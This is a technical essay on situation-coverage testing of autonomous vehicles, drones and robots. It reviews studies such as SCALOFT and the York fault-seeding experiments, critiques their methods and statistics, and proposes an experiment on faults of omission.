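A prepared list can also work with recorded drives. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 95 types of traffic conflict from a large study of human drivers. People label a small number of clips, and an AI model that handles images and text learns from them and labels many more. A much smaller model then learns to predict the labels from data that the vehicle's software has already computed. Counting what happened on real roads therefore takes little extra computation, but a wrong prediction could mark a conflict as covered when it never occurred.

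Measures that depend on the vehicle's sensors also miss whatever the sensors miss. If the courier robot's camera can't detect the sheet of glass, a test with the glass adds nothing to the score. A simulator has a record of the glass, but only if a tester thought to add it.

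## How a failure is recognised when no detailed requirement exists

Suppose a test puts the courier robot on snow, and the robot slides. A person, or more likely a program, must then decide whether it failed. Testers normally compare a system's behaviour with its requirements, but nobody foresaw snow, so no requirement covers driving on it. Software testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is any means of deciding what the right outcome of a test is. According to *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), automating this decision remains an unresolved challenge. Many simulated driving tests simply check whether the car went out of bounds.

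### General rules and detailed requirements

Alexander and colleagues propose judging every run by high-level safety requirements, general rules that apply in any situation. One of their examples is that the robot must not touch a human while moving above a certain speed. Engineers derive from these rules detailed requirements that programmers can implement. For example, if the robot detects a solid object that it must not damage and would hit in two seconds, its software must send a maximum-braking command to each wheel motor within 0.1 seconds.

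On snow, the courier can meet the detailed requirement and still break the general rule. It detects a child and sends the braking command in time, but its wheels lock and it slides into the child. A tester who checked only the braking command would record a pass, while one who used the general rule would record a failure and learn that the detailed requirement is probably wrong or incomplete. Alexander and colleagues suspect that finding such flaws in requirements will be the main benefit of their method over requirements-based testing, which mostly verifies a specification and does little to validate it.

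General rules are fairly easy to check in a simulator. Hawkins and Alexander had their program log an accident whenever the car hit a parked car, hit a moving car, left the road or crossed the centre line without justification. They imagine a vehicle whose designers never thought specifically about box junctions, where drivers must not enter a marked area unless their exit is clear. Its ordinary driving rules might work at most box junctions and be dangerous at a few. The program could log a collision at one of those few even though nobody had written a requirement for box junctions.

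### A drone in a dark mine

In the SCALOFT study, *Making Autonomous Drones Safer Through Situation Coverage based Safety Testing* (2025), Proma and colleagues test this approach on a simulated drone that surveys a mine. The drone starts in an open space, flies into the mine, turns a corner, passes close to a wall and returns the same way. It has a depth camera and a bump sensor, and slows down when its software detects a person in the camera images.

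The situation space has five axes with two values each:

| Axis | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a corner | not required | required |
| Obstacle on the path | no | yes |
| Waypoints | all in open space | at least one near a wall |
| Lighting | default | total darkness |
| Person | absent | present |

A program picks one of the 32 cells at random, runs the flight and checks two safety requirements. The drone must avoid collisions under all operating conditions, and when it detects a person within a specified distance, it must slow down and avoid a collision. If the drone breaks either requirement, the program logs the situation with an identifier that records where and when it happened.

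In total darkness, the drone followed its route for a short distance and rounded a corner, because its depth camera could still detect some of its surroundings, but then it hit a bar. Proma and colleagues could count this as a failure without needing a requirement for flying in the dark, because the drone had broken the rule against collisions.

As worded, the second requirement applies only once the drone has detected a person, so a drone that never detects anyone cannot break it. This could matter in the eight cells that combine a person with total darkness, where ordinary camera images may be useless. Testers could fix this by using the person's true position in the simulator to decide when the drone should have slowed down.

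### From the collision to a new component

Proma and colleagues log the collision for later analysis. The steps below are an invented example of what an engineering team could do next.

The team first repeats the flight with the lights on and everything else unchanged. The drone passes the bar safely, so darkness was at least part of the cause. The engineers then check the detailed requirements and find that the drone must steer around any obstacle it detects within 2 metres. The log shows that the drone never detected the bar, so it didn't violate this requirement. But no requirement covers what it should do when it can't see well enough to detect obstacles.

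The team could add the requirement "in total darkness, the drone shall stop and hover". A better version would be "whenever the depth camera returns too little data to detect a bar within stopping distance, the drone shall stop and hover", because that also covers thick dust, which is not on any of the five axes. Programmers implement this with a component that checks the quality of the depth data. The team reruns the dark flight to see whether the fix works, and the lit flights to see whether the drone now stops when it shouldn't. They also add the new component to the list for component coverage.

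Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, suggest attaching an explicit set of conditions to each such requirement. For example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must correctly locate the pedestrians there under a listed combination of camera problems. Problems that arise from use, such as scratches and a misplaced sensor, give 108 combinations, and each can become a condition in a requirement. This is a position paper, so it doesn't test whether engineers write better requirements this way. *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (2024) also describes using the results of drone simulations to revise both the requirements and the tests.

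### Three faults added on purpose

Proma and colleagues put faults into the drone to check that SCALOFT could detect failures. They chose the faults with guide words, much as the Bristol team did for its robot waiter. They took the words from HAZOP, a standard form of hazard analysis.

| Guide word | Fault | What happened | Requirement broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | The drone detects a person 3 seconds late | It failed to slow down | Slow down near people |
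| Unintended | The drone gets a false collision signal every 20 seconds | After a false signal, it hit a wall | Avoid collisions |
| More | A larger "goal threshold", presumably the distance at which a waypoint counts as reached | It navigated wrongly and crashed before the next waypoint | Avoid collisions |

The two general requirements were enough to expose all three faults. However, each fault makes an existing behaviour late, spurious or excessive rather than removing it, so the flight in the dark is better evidence about faults of omission. Proma followed this up in October 2026 with five faults in the flight-control code.

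A broken rule also doesn't show which fault caused it. In Hawkins and Alexander's simulator, about a third of runs had an accident even with no added faults.

### What a general rule cannot settle

Even a perfectly functioning automated vehicle can't avoid every collision (*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, 2020). Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 5 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. The car needs about 15 metres to brake on a dry road, so it can't stop in time.

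Testers could calculate whether any braking or steering would have prevented the collision once the pedestrian appeared, and not count it as a failure if nothing would have. But perhaps the car was passing the van too fast. To settle this, somebody has to decide what speed is reasonable beside parked vans, which is a detailed requirement.

Hawkins and Alexander's rule about the centre line has the same difficulty, because a program needs a definition of "without justification" to apply it. Overtaking a parked car may justify crossing the line. Whoever writes the definition could easily overlook a lorry carrying half a house, just as the car's designers did.

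A rule can also leave out a serious harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the person underneath. A test that ended at the first impact would have missed the dragging. The paper also cites 74 incidents in which, according to the San Francisco Fire Department, robotaxis interfered with its work. A rule that counts only collisions could miss some of these, because a car can block a fire engine without touching anything.

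Safety standards differ on which harms to count. Koopman and Widen explain that ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, defines harm as injury to people, while UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property, animals and the environment. A car that crushed a riderless bicycle could therefore pass a test based on ISO 26262's definition but fail one based on UL 4600's.

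A machine can be safe but useless. A drone that never took off would meet both of SCALOFT's requirements in all 32 cells. Testers can also require the drone to finish its survey within a certain time, but then they have to decide when it should abandon the survey.

Robotaxis commonly slow down or stop when they can't continue safely, but on a public road this can itself be dangerous. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents in which it caused trouble. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. In 2026, one reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance, though a simulation without the ambulance would have recorded the stop as safe.

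### Turning results into probabilities

A vehicle that passes one test with a person nearby might still hit somebody on the hundredth. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives situations a probability of failure instead of a pass or a fail. Its example is a vehicle that patrols a warehouse with automatic doors between its rooms.

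The vehicle must keep a minimum distance from fixed objects, people and other vehicles, and slow down in narrow passages. The minimum distance from moving objects assumes the worst case, in which the vehicle and the object approach each other at full speed. A near miss can therefore count as a failure, even if nothing collides.

Four yes-or-no axes define the situations: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, whether there is an obstacle, whether there is a person, and whether there is another vehicle. They give 2⁴ = 16 cells, of which the study keeps 12. Each of those 12 becomes a state in a discrete-time Markov chain, a model that moves between states in steps, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. One more state represents failure and is absorbing, which means the model can never leave it.

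In situation 1, the vehicle is not at a door and has nothing around it. The next step has five possible outcomes:

| Next state | Probability |
|---|---|
| Situation 1 again | 0.85 |
| Situation 2 (another vehicle appears) | 0.05 |
| Situation 3 (a person appears) | 0.03 |
| Situation 9 (the vehicle passes through a door) | 0.06 |
| Failure | 0.01 |

The probability of failing in a single step is 0.076 from situation 2 and 0.07 from situation 3. To find the probability of failing within two steps from situation 1, add the chance of failing at once to the chance of moving somewhere else and failing there:

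0.01 + (0.85 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.076) + (0.03 × 0.07) = 0.0244

The route through situation 9 adds 0.06 times the probability of failing in one step from there, so the total is at least 0.0244.

For longer periods, a program called PRISM does the same calculation. If F(s, k) is the probability of failing within k steps from situation s, then

F(s, k) = P(s → failure) + the sum over all situations s′ of P(s → s′) × F(s′, k − 1)

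with F(s, 0) = 0. Proma and colleagues asked for the probability of failure in fewer than ten steps. As PRISM's *The P operator* explains, the limit in this kind of model counts transitions, not seconds, so the results can't be read as failures per hour.

The probabilities range from 0.439 to 0.112. These are the results for the eight situations away from doors:

| Around the vehicle at the start | Probability of failure |
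|---|---|
| Another vehicle | 0.439 |
| An obstacle and another vehicle | 0.418 |
| A person | 0.370 |
| An obstacle | 0.276 |
| A person and another vehicle | 0.220 |
| Nothing | 0.201 |
| An obstacle and a person | 0.163 |
| An obstacle, a person and another vehicle | 0.112 |

The most crowded of the 12 situations comes out as the safest, safer even than an empty aisle. A vehicle that slowed to a crawl in a crowd might produce this result, but Proma and colleagues don't give that explanation, and their inputs may not be real measurements. They describe the probabilities as coming from tests, but they don't report how many runs they did, and they write "we assume" about which situations the tests never reached. They present the warehouse as an illustration of the method, so the ranking shouldn't be taken as evidence about a real vehicle.

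Measuring such inputs would take a lot of testing. In the model, for example, the probability that an obstacle appears in the next step from situation 2 is 0.001. Testers would expect to see an obstacle about once in 1,000 such steps, so they would need many thousands of them to estimate the probability well.

### The four situations left out

The four missing cells are those in which the vehicle is at a door and an obstacle is present. The model has no states for these situations, so it assigns them a probability of zero. Its guarantees therefore hold only for a warehouse where the vehicle never encounters an obstacle at a door. This omission matters because the study's own hazard analysis had identified doors as critical. Proma and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out unobserved situations can exclude rare but dangerous ones.

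A situation's absence from the tests is also weak evidence that it is rare. Suppose the tests included 300 steps at doors and no obstacle in any of them. If the true chance of an obstacle were 1% per step, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 steps (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A more cautious model would keep the four cells, assume a 1% chance of entering them from a door, and treat entering any of them as a failure. The result would probably be too pessimistic, but it would not depend on doorways staying clear.

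*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up method that updates the probabilities while the system is running. If the model predicts that the system will break a safety requirement, a program finds the riskiest situation and turns it into a dead end, then repeats this until the model meets the requirements. This worked in 14 of 20 cases in a simplified example with an autonomous ship and randomly generated disturbances.

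But the requirements were very loose. One was that the probability of a near-catastrophic collision within the next 50 situations must be below 0.95, so a ship with a 94% chance of such a collision would have met it. The dead ends in the model also correspond to an emergency stop, after which a ship can no longer fail, whereas a real ship that stops in a busy channel can still be hit.

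## Whether situation coverage finds more faults than random testing

So far, situation coverage hasn't been shown to find clearly more faults than random testing. In three experiments between 2019 and 2023, researchers at York put faults into a simulated car, and tests spread widely over the situation space did no better, or hardly better, than tests chosen at random. In a fourth experiment, from October 2026, the tests did much better than random ones, but they did so by concentrating on dangerous situations instead of covering more situations.

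### Seven faults in a simple car

Hawkins and Alexander ran the first comparison in 2019, using their 216 cells and the filter that discards maps from cells already covered. They wanted to know whether the filter finds a more varied set of faults than random testing in the same computing time.

They wrote 20 faults for the car's software and used seven. Two slightly misplaced the car's waypoints. Three weakened its search for road markings, for example by halving the range. The last two mattered only during overtaking. One stopped the car from turning towards its waypoint, and the other made it look for obstacles straight ahead instead of where it was about to go.

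The program ran every map seven times, once with each fault, and the researchers repeated the whole comparison five times. These are the averages:

| | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Situation coverage | about 80% | 36% |
| Faults found by all the maps together | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |

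Each map chosen for coverage revealed slightly more faults on average than a random map (5.05 against 4.50), but random testing ran more maps in the same computing time (218 against 170). In total, the random maps revealed a fault about 980 times and the maps chosen for coverage about 860 times.

The faults were too easy to find for the comparison to separate the two methods. If one random map in five reveals all seven faults, a tester needs about five maps on average to find them all, but the random generator ran 218 maps. Hawkins and Alexander point out that if a single map can reveal every fault, testers don't need a variety of maps.

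They also made sets of maps with coverage between about 38% and 68% and checked whether higher coverage went with a higher percentage of runs that found a fault. The two were only weakly related, with an r² of 0.17, which means that differences in coverage accounted for about 17% of the variation in that percentage. The percentage is an imperfect measure, though, because a broader set of tests could find more kinds of fault without a larger share of its runs finding one.

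A bigger problem is that about a third of runs had an accident with no seeded fault. The experiment counted a seeded fault as found if its code ran and the car had an accident in the same run, whatever caused the accident. A harmless fault whose code ran on every map would therefore be counted as found on about a third of maps, and the chance of it being counted at least once in ten maps would be about 98% (1 − (2/3)¹⁰). Seven such faults would produce an average of about 2.3 finds per map.

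So the averages of 5.05 and 4.50 include an unknown number of false positives. The coverage-guided maps may also have the higher average partly because their journeys were longer, which gave the car more time to have an accident of any kind.

That lead was largest for the two overtaking faults. The share of runs that found them was 16 percentage points higher with coverage guidance, compared with 3 to 6 points for the other five faults. Hawkins and Alexander think the longer journeys explain this too, since a car that travels further is more likely to have to overtake. This is a benefit of having journey length as an axis, but a tester could get much of it by setting the random generator to produce longer journeys.

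Hawkins and Alexander chose easy faults because the background accidents would have hidden harder ones. They concluded that situation coverage probably does not significantly benefit simple research software, but predicted that it would be valuable for more complex, mature software.

### Three camera faults at a T-junction

In 2021, Tahir and Alexander repeated the comparison in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with realistic graphics and physics. Their car approaches a T-junction where one other vehicle is on a conflicting path. The car uses a neural network to detect that vehicle in images from a single camera, and makes an emergency stop if the vehicle seems too close.

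Each of the three faults changed one setting. With fault 1, the car reacts to a vehicle only if the network detects it with at least 95% confidence. With fault 2, the car ignores vehicles away from the centre of the image. With fault 3, it ignores vehicles until they are extremely close.

Tahir and Alexander ran 100 simulations of a fault-free car with each generator, then 100 more for each fault. The fault-free car crashed 30 times with each generator, partly because of weaknesses in its own software and partly because the other vehicle sometimes turned into it. They subtracted these 30 crashes from each later total and counted the rest as the number of times the tests had triggered the fault.

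| Fault | Random: crashes | Random: triggered | Situation coverage: crashes | Situation coverage: triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | | 30 | |
| 1 | 69 | 39 | 58 | 28 |
| 2 | 54 | 24 | 51 | 21 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 37 | 7 |

Random testing did better on all three faults. But the largest gap was 69 crashes to 58, and if the two generators were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The results therefore don't establish that random testing is better, though they make it unlikely that situation coverage had a large advantage.

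### Are the failure rates more reliable?

Tahir and Alexander also claim that spreading tests evenly over the 12 types of encounter gives more reliable failure rates, because a random generator might produce one of those types only once in 100 runs.

If a generator picks among 12 encounters at random 100 times, there is only about a 2% chance that any of them gets fewer than two runs. Typically, the least-tested encounter gets about four runs, compared with about eight under an even spread. For an encounter with a true failure rate of 50%, the standard error is about 25 percentage points with four runs and 18 with eight. An even spread therefore improves the estimate modestly, but both estimates are poor.

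An even spread can still help engineers see where a car is weak. Tahir and Alexander noticed that crashes became more common as standing water increased, which they attributed to noise in the camera images. Low road friction made no clear difference, but they had only about 17 runs for each level of friction, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

An even spread gives each encounter one-twelfth of the runs, even if it makes up only 1% of the encounters in real traffic, so the overall crash rate from such tests should not be read as the risk on real roads. To get a realistic overall rate, testers have to weight each encounter's crash rate by how often cars meet it.

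### Subtler faults

Proma and Alexander suspected that the 2021 faults had been too crude. Random testing does well when almost any test will reveal a fault, so they expected situation coverage to pull ahead once the faults were harder to find. In 2023 they reproduced the framework and moved the three settings part of the way back to normal:

| Setting | Normal | 2021 fault | 2023 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
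| Certainty the network needs | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Part of the image that counts | 0.02 to 0.98 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Distance at which the car reacts | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Random testing again did better than situation coverage. The two methods were close on fault 2, but Proma and Alexander concluded that situation coverage did not perform well with either set of faults.

In two of three sets of tests on the fault-free car, the generators produced about the same number of crashes. In the other set, the random generator produced many more. Such counts can therefore vary a lot even when there is no fault to find.

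With fault 3, the tests guided by situation coverage produced 27 crashes, fewer than the same car had without the fault. Using the 30 fault-free crashes of 2021 as the baseline, the subtraction method would give −3 as the number of times the tests triggered the fault, which is impossible.

Chance is enough to explain this result. If a car crashes in 30% of its runs, a set of 100 runs will often have four or five crashes more or fewer than 30. Proma and Alexander suggest that the car's simple software and single camera may be responsible.

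The fault may also have made little difference. Proma and Alexander treat the distances as metres, and a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour needs about 5 metres to stop on a dry road. Braking at 2.5 metres is therefore often too late, so waiting until 1.5 metres changes few outcomes. Braking later might occasionally prevent a crash, if the car gets through the junction instead of stopping in the other vehicle's path.

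Subtraction hides such effects because it gives only the net change. Suppose fault 3 caused 10 new crashes and prevented 13 others. The total would fall by three, and the tester would conclude that the tests had missed the fault. Comparing each run with a fault-free run from the same starting point would reveal the 10 new crashes.

### How much an even spread could gain

A simple calculation suggests why the first three experiments found so little. Suppose there are N cells, the random generator is equally likely to pick any of them, and a fault appears in only one cell. If the fault appears every time the car enters that cell, N tests with one in each cell are certain to find it. N random tests find it with probability

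1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ ≈ 0.63

because some cells get several tests and others get none. This is about the best case for an even spread, and random testing can catch up by running more tests. With 4.6 times as many, it has a 99% chance of finding the fault.

Now suppose the fault appears in only one in ten runs in its cell, because it also depends on the exact speed and timing. One test in each cell then has a 10% chance of finding it, compared with 9.5% for N random tests, so situation coverage has little advantage left.

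Situation coverage has more room to improve on a random generator that favours some cells. In the 2019 experiment, the random generator's 218 maps covered only 78 of the 216 cells, when they would have covered about 137 if every cell had been equally likely. But the faults were so widespread that the cells it missed didn't matter.

An even spread should therefore help most when a fault occurs in only a few cells but shows up reliably in them, and when testers can run about as many tests as there are cells. The 2023 faults were subtler than those of 2021, but they were still present at every junction and in all weather. There were also about 20 million cells, far more than the number of tests the testers could run.

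### A drone in dangerous conditions

In October 2026, Proma reported a much bigger difference, using the simulated mine drone from the SCALOFT study. The method was mutation testing, in which testers make slightly changed versions of a program, called mutants, and check whether their tests detect the changes. Proma made five mutants of the drone's flight controller, the open-source autopilot PX4.

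One set of tests used situations picked at random from the drone's operational design domain. The other used only situations with a fuzzy risk score above 0.7, such as narrow tunnels with very little light. Each mutant flew ten times under each method:

| Mutant | What changed | Detected by random tests | Detected by high-risk tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | an arithmetic operator | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
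| M2 | a boundary condition | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| M3 | a state or assignment | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| M4 | the logic of a condition | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| M5 | arithmetic and state together | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | | 12 of 50 (24%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |

Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large. Proma's explanation is that many random flights were in wide, well-lit tunnels, where a faulty controller can still fly safely, while difficult conditions stress the controller enough to expose the fault. The totals fit this account. If high-risk situations exposed a mutant 96% of the time, other situations never did, and a quarter of the random situations were high-risk, random testing would score 24%.

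But this experiment tested risk targeting. The filter deliberately leaves out every situation with a score of 0.7 or less, so the tests it selects can never cover the whole situation space. Proma doesn't compare how many cells the two methods reached, and the random tests may well have covered more of the space. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether raising situation coverage finds more faults. If anything, it suggests that a team that can run only a few simulations should concentrate them on high-risk situations.

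It also lacks an important control, because Proma doesn't report flying the unmodified controller in the same high-risk situations. In mutation testing, a test normally detects a mutant when the mutant behaves differently from the original program. If the original drone also crashes in narrow, dark tunnels, a crash there doesn't show that the test detected the mutant.

The published figures don't show how many of the 48 failures that Proma reports came from the mutations. If the unmodified controller failed in nine out of ten high-risk flights, five harmless mutants would fail in about 45 out of 50, close to the reported 48. If the unmodified controller never failed, the mutations would have caused all 48 failures.

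Even the unmodified drone might often fail where the risk score is high, because the score is meant to show how likely a situation is to lead to unsafe behaviour or failure. The detection rates in the high-risk tests are also nearly the same for all five mutants, as one would expect if the tunnels, rather than the mutations, were causing most of the failures. But the rates would also be similar if all five mutants were serious faults that any difficult flight exposes.

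M5 passed all ten random flights, so the drone evidently copes with ordinary conditions most of the time, but those passes are little evidence of how the original controller would perform in the dark. Another 50 flights with that controller would probably be enough to find out.

### Evidence from other groups

The strongest recent evidence from outside York is Cui and colleagues' August 2026 study of AI-generated traffic, which compared several ways of choosing 100 test runs from a larger pool. One method chose whichever run added most to coverage, another chose at random, and a third chose the runs with the highest risk scores. The team's own method, WM-Cov, combined coverage with risk and realism and penalised duplicates.

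The first pool held 1,219 events from a traffic simulator. Only 230 were valid failures of the driving system, and 690 were artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a gap in the simulator's map. The researchers built the second pool to resemble the mix of useful and misleading runs that an AI simulator might produce.

| How the 100 runs were chosen | Valid failures, first pool | Valid failures, second pool | Kinds of failure, second pool |
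|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 17 | 47 | 6 |
| Random | 15 | 71 | 5 |
| Risk only | 100 | 61 | 6 |
| WM-Cov | 99 | 76 | 6 |

In the first pool, choosing events for coverage found no more valid failures than random choice would be expected to find. About 19% of the events were valid failures, so a random choice of 100 should contain about 19, while the coverage method found 17. It also picked 58 artefacts, because a simulator error can fill an empty cell just as a real event can.

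In the second pool, coverage found clearly fewer failures than random choice, probably because it selects for variety and so picks fewer cases of any common kind. But it found all six kinds of failure, while random choice found five. A sixth kind of failure may be more useful to an engineer who has to fix the faults than two dozen repeats of the other five.

The study is limited evidence about situation coverage for two reasons. Its coverage score counts the kind of failure as well as the surroundings, so choosing runs for coverage was almost certain to find many kinds of failure. All the methods also chose from finished runs that already had risk scores, and picking out 100 failures from those is far easier than predicting which situations will cause them.

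Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, found a related limit in a simulated surgical robot that draws a needle out of an eye. They defined the starting position by two angles and an insertion depth, and divided the feasible positions into cells. They compared a systematic sweep through the positions with random and genetic searches, and concluded that covering every cell does not reveal everything the robot can do within the cells. This is direct evidence against a strict uniformity hypothesis, even with only three axes.

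Coverage has a better record in ordinary software. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, examined 295,624 sets of tests for configurable open-source programs. The share of value combinations that a set covered predicted how well it detected faults. They also cite Kuhn and colleagues, who found that testing all pairs of values could detect over 70% of the faults in several software projects, and testing all triples about 90%.

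The difference probably arises because a configuration describes an ordinary software test almost completely. A program that crashes with one combination of browser, network and database will usually crash with it again. But a cell such as "lorry at a crossroads in fog" leaves the speeds, distances and timing open.

Some researchers have found that coverage does predict failures in simulated vehicles. Hildebrandt and colleagues reported a strong correlation between their sensor-based measure and crashes. *Towards Reliable AI* (2023) reports a strong correlation between its own measures of test diversity and the number of bugs found, but zero, weak or inconsistent correlations for the other diversity measures it tested. Whether a measure predicts failures seems to depend largely on which features it counts. In both studies, the researchers who evaluated the successful measures had also designed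 them.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) is an interview study of practitioners at several companies. The participants described ways to add more scenarios but no established method for deciding when they had covered enough, so companies don't appear to have solved this problem privately.

### What the seeded faults leave out

None of the four York experiments tested the claim that started this research, which is that component coverage can miss a behaviour nobody built.

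The 18 faults all change something that exists, by misplacing a waypoint, raising a threshold or altering an operator in the flight controller. The closest to a fault of omission is the one that makes the car stop turning towards its waypoint while overtaking. But the car still has code for overtaking, so a tester who wanted full component coverage would have to make it overtake. None of the faults removes a behaviour so completely that no trace of it remains in the list of components.

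The experiments also compared situation coverage only with random testing, and none of them measured how much of the vehicle's code the tests had run. A random test can put a car in an unusual situation by chance, whereas a tester guided by component coverage may stop as soon as every branch has run. Finding fewer faults than random testing therefore doesn't mean that situation coverage would find fewer than component coverage.

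The missing measurement is feasible. *Dance of the ADS* (2024) tested several driving systems in simulation and recorded which lines of code ran in the perception, planning and control modules of one of them, Autoware.

Finally, both generators in each York experiment drew on the same range of situations. In the T-junction tests, for example, the random generator picked from the same 12 encounters and the same weather settings as the other generator, so random testing also benefited from the work of listing them. The experiments compare two ways of choosing situations from a list, but the 2015 argument is mainly about what having such a list adds.

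### An experiment on missing behaviour

To test the original claim, researchers could start with a simulated vehicle that rarely fails and make perhaps 20 versions of it, each without the handling of one circumstance, such as snow, over-wide vehicles or dark traffic lights. Each removal has to be complete, so for snow it would include the label in the classifier, the branch in the planner and the written requirement. If a neural network handles snow, they would retrain it without any examples of snow.

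People who will not do the testing should choose the 20 circumstances, perhaps from incident reports. Separate teams, who don't know what is missing, then build the tests:

- The first team gets the code and adds tests until they have run every component that can be reached.
- The second gets a description of where the vehicle will operate, lists situations and covers as many cells as it can.
- The third runs the simulator's ordinary random traffic.

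All three teams use a simulator that can produce all 20 circumstances, and all get the same computing time. If the first team reaches full component coverage early, the researchers should record the faults it has found by then and let it continue with random tests. Otherwise the second team might find more faults just by running more simulations.

The researchers judge every run by the same general safety rules. They also repeat each test with the complete vehicle, and count an omission as found only if the reduced vehicle fails where the complete one passes. This excludes most of the background accidents that affected the 2019 and 2021 results, and provides the control that the drone study lacked. Because simulated traffic can vary between runs, they would need to repeat each pair of tests several times.

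If the 2015 argument is right, the first team will often report full component coverage while omissions remain, and the second team will find more of them. For each omission the second team misses, the researchers should record whether the circumstance was absent from its list, was listed but never tested, or came up in a test that the vehicle happened to pass. A better generator could help when a listed circumstance was never tested, and repeated runs could help when the vehicle happened to pass, but neither would help with a circumstance missing from the list, such as snow.

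## What situation coverage can itself leave out

The argument that Alexander and colleagues made against component coverage applies equally to situation coverage, because people write the list of situations and can leave something out. Suppose a tester gives the weather axis the values dry, wet and icy. The tests can then reach every cell and score 100% situation coverage without any snow. If somebody adds "snow" as a fourth value, the score drops to 75%, just as branch coverage did when the programmer added a branch for snow.

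Careful work can reduce the number of situations that situation coverage misses, but it can't guarantee that none are missed. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, note that it is always possible to find a new type of scenario in the real world. According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), nobody can define an operational design domain (ODD) that describes every situation the vehicle must cope with. In simple environments such as motorways, though, engineers know the typical conditions, objects and behaviour. This limitation therefore matters more for a courier robot on suburban streets than for a car that stays on the motorway.

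Testers also leave things out on purpose. For the SCALOFT study, Proma and colleagues started from a description of the mine that includes airflow, moisture, temperature, dust, light, methane and machinery, but of these, only light became one of their five axes. Flying the drone in all 32 cells would score 100% without showing how it behaves in dust. Anyone can find this gap by comparing the description with the axes, but if nobody thought of snow, there is no fuller list to reveal the omission.

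### Effects the simulator doesn't have

Including snow in the list of situations to test only helps if the simulator can reproduce it. Suppose the simulator's "snow" setting turns the ground white but leaves it with the grip of dry tarmac. The courier robot brakes, stops in 15 metres and passes, and the tester marks the snow cell as covered. This is worse than leaving snow off the list, because anyone who checks the list will see a pass for snow.

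Hawkins and Alexander's simulated world contains straight roads, T-junctions, dead ends, parked cars and moving cars. It has no pedestrians or weather, so no choice of axes could have revealed a fault that depends on either.

Crude simulators can still be useful. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) cites earlier work in which a low-fidelity simulation exposed bugs in a robot's navigation. To check whether a simulator models snow accurately, a team could brake the real robot on snow at low speed and see whether the simulated robot stops in the same distance.

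### Would the analysts forget the same things?

Alexander and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They accept that testers may share the programmers' wrong assumptions, but argue that defining a situation space, "a very indirect way of defining tests", gives analysts a better chance of making different mistakes. For example, an analyst asks what can lie on a road rather than what the robot should do on ice, which is the programmer's question. Hawkins and Alexander add that the analysts won't necessarily make fewer mistakes.

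How much this helps depends on how far the mistakes overlap:

P(both miss it) = P(designers miss it) × P(analysts miss it, given that the designers did)

Suppose the designers and the analysts each miss 10% of the circumstances that matter. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If the analysts miss half of what the designers missed, together they miss 5%. If they always miss the same things, together they still miss 10%, and the second list adds nothing.

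Both York papers cite a 1986 experiment on a similar question. Some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several people each write a version of the same program, then taking a vote among the versions' outputs. This works best if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether they do, with nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine.

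The students worked from the same specification and had instructions not to discuss it with each other. Each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

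Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as the roughly 127 expected if failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson blame this small omission on an incomplete analysis of the cases, since the specification was clear.

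The overlap varied widely. One California program failed on all 323 inputs that made one Virginia program fail. Another California program failed 9,656 times, more than any other program, but at most 105 of those failures coincided with a failure of any Virginia program. A second person's blind spots can be nearly the same as the first person's or almost entirely different, and it is hard to know in advance which.

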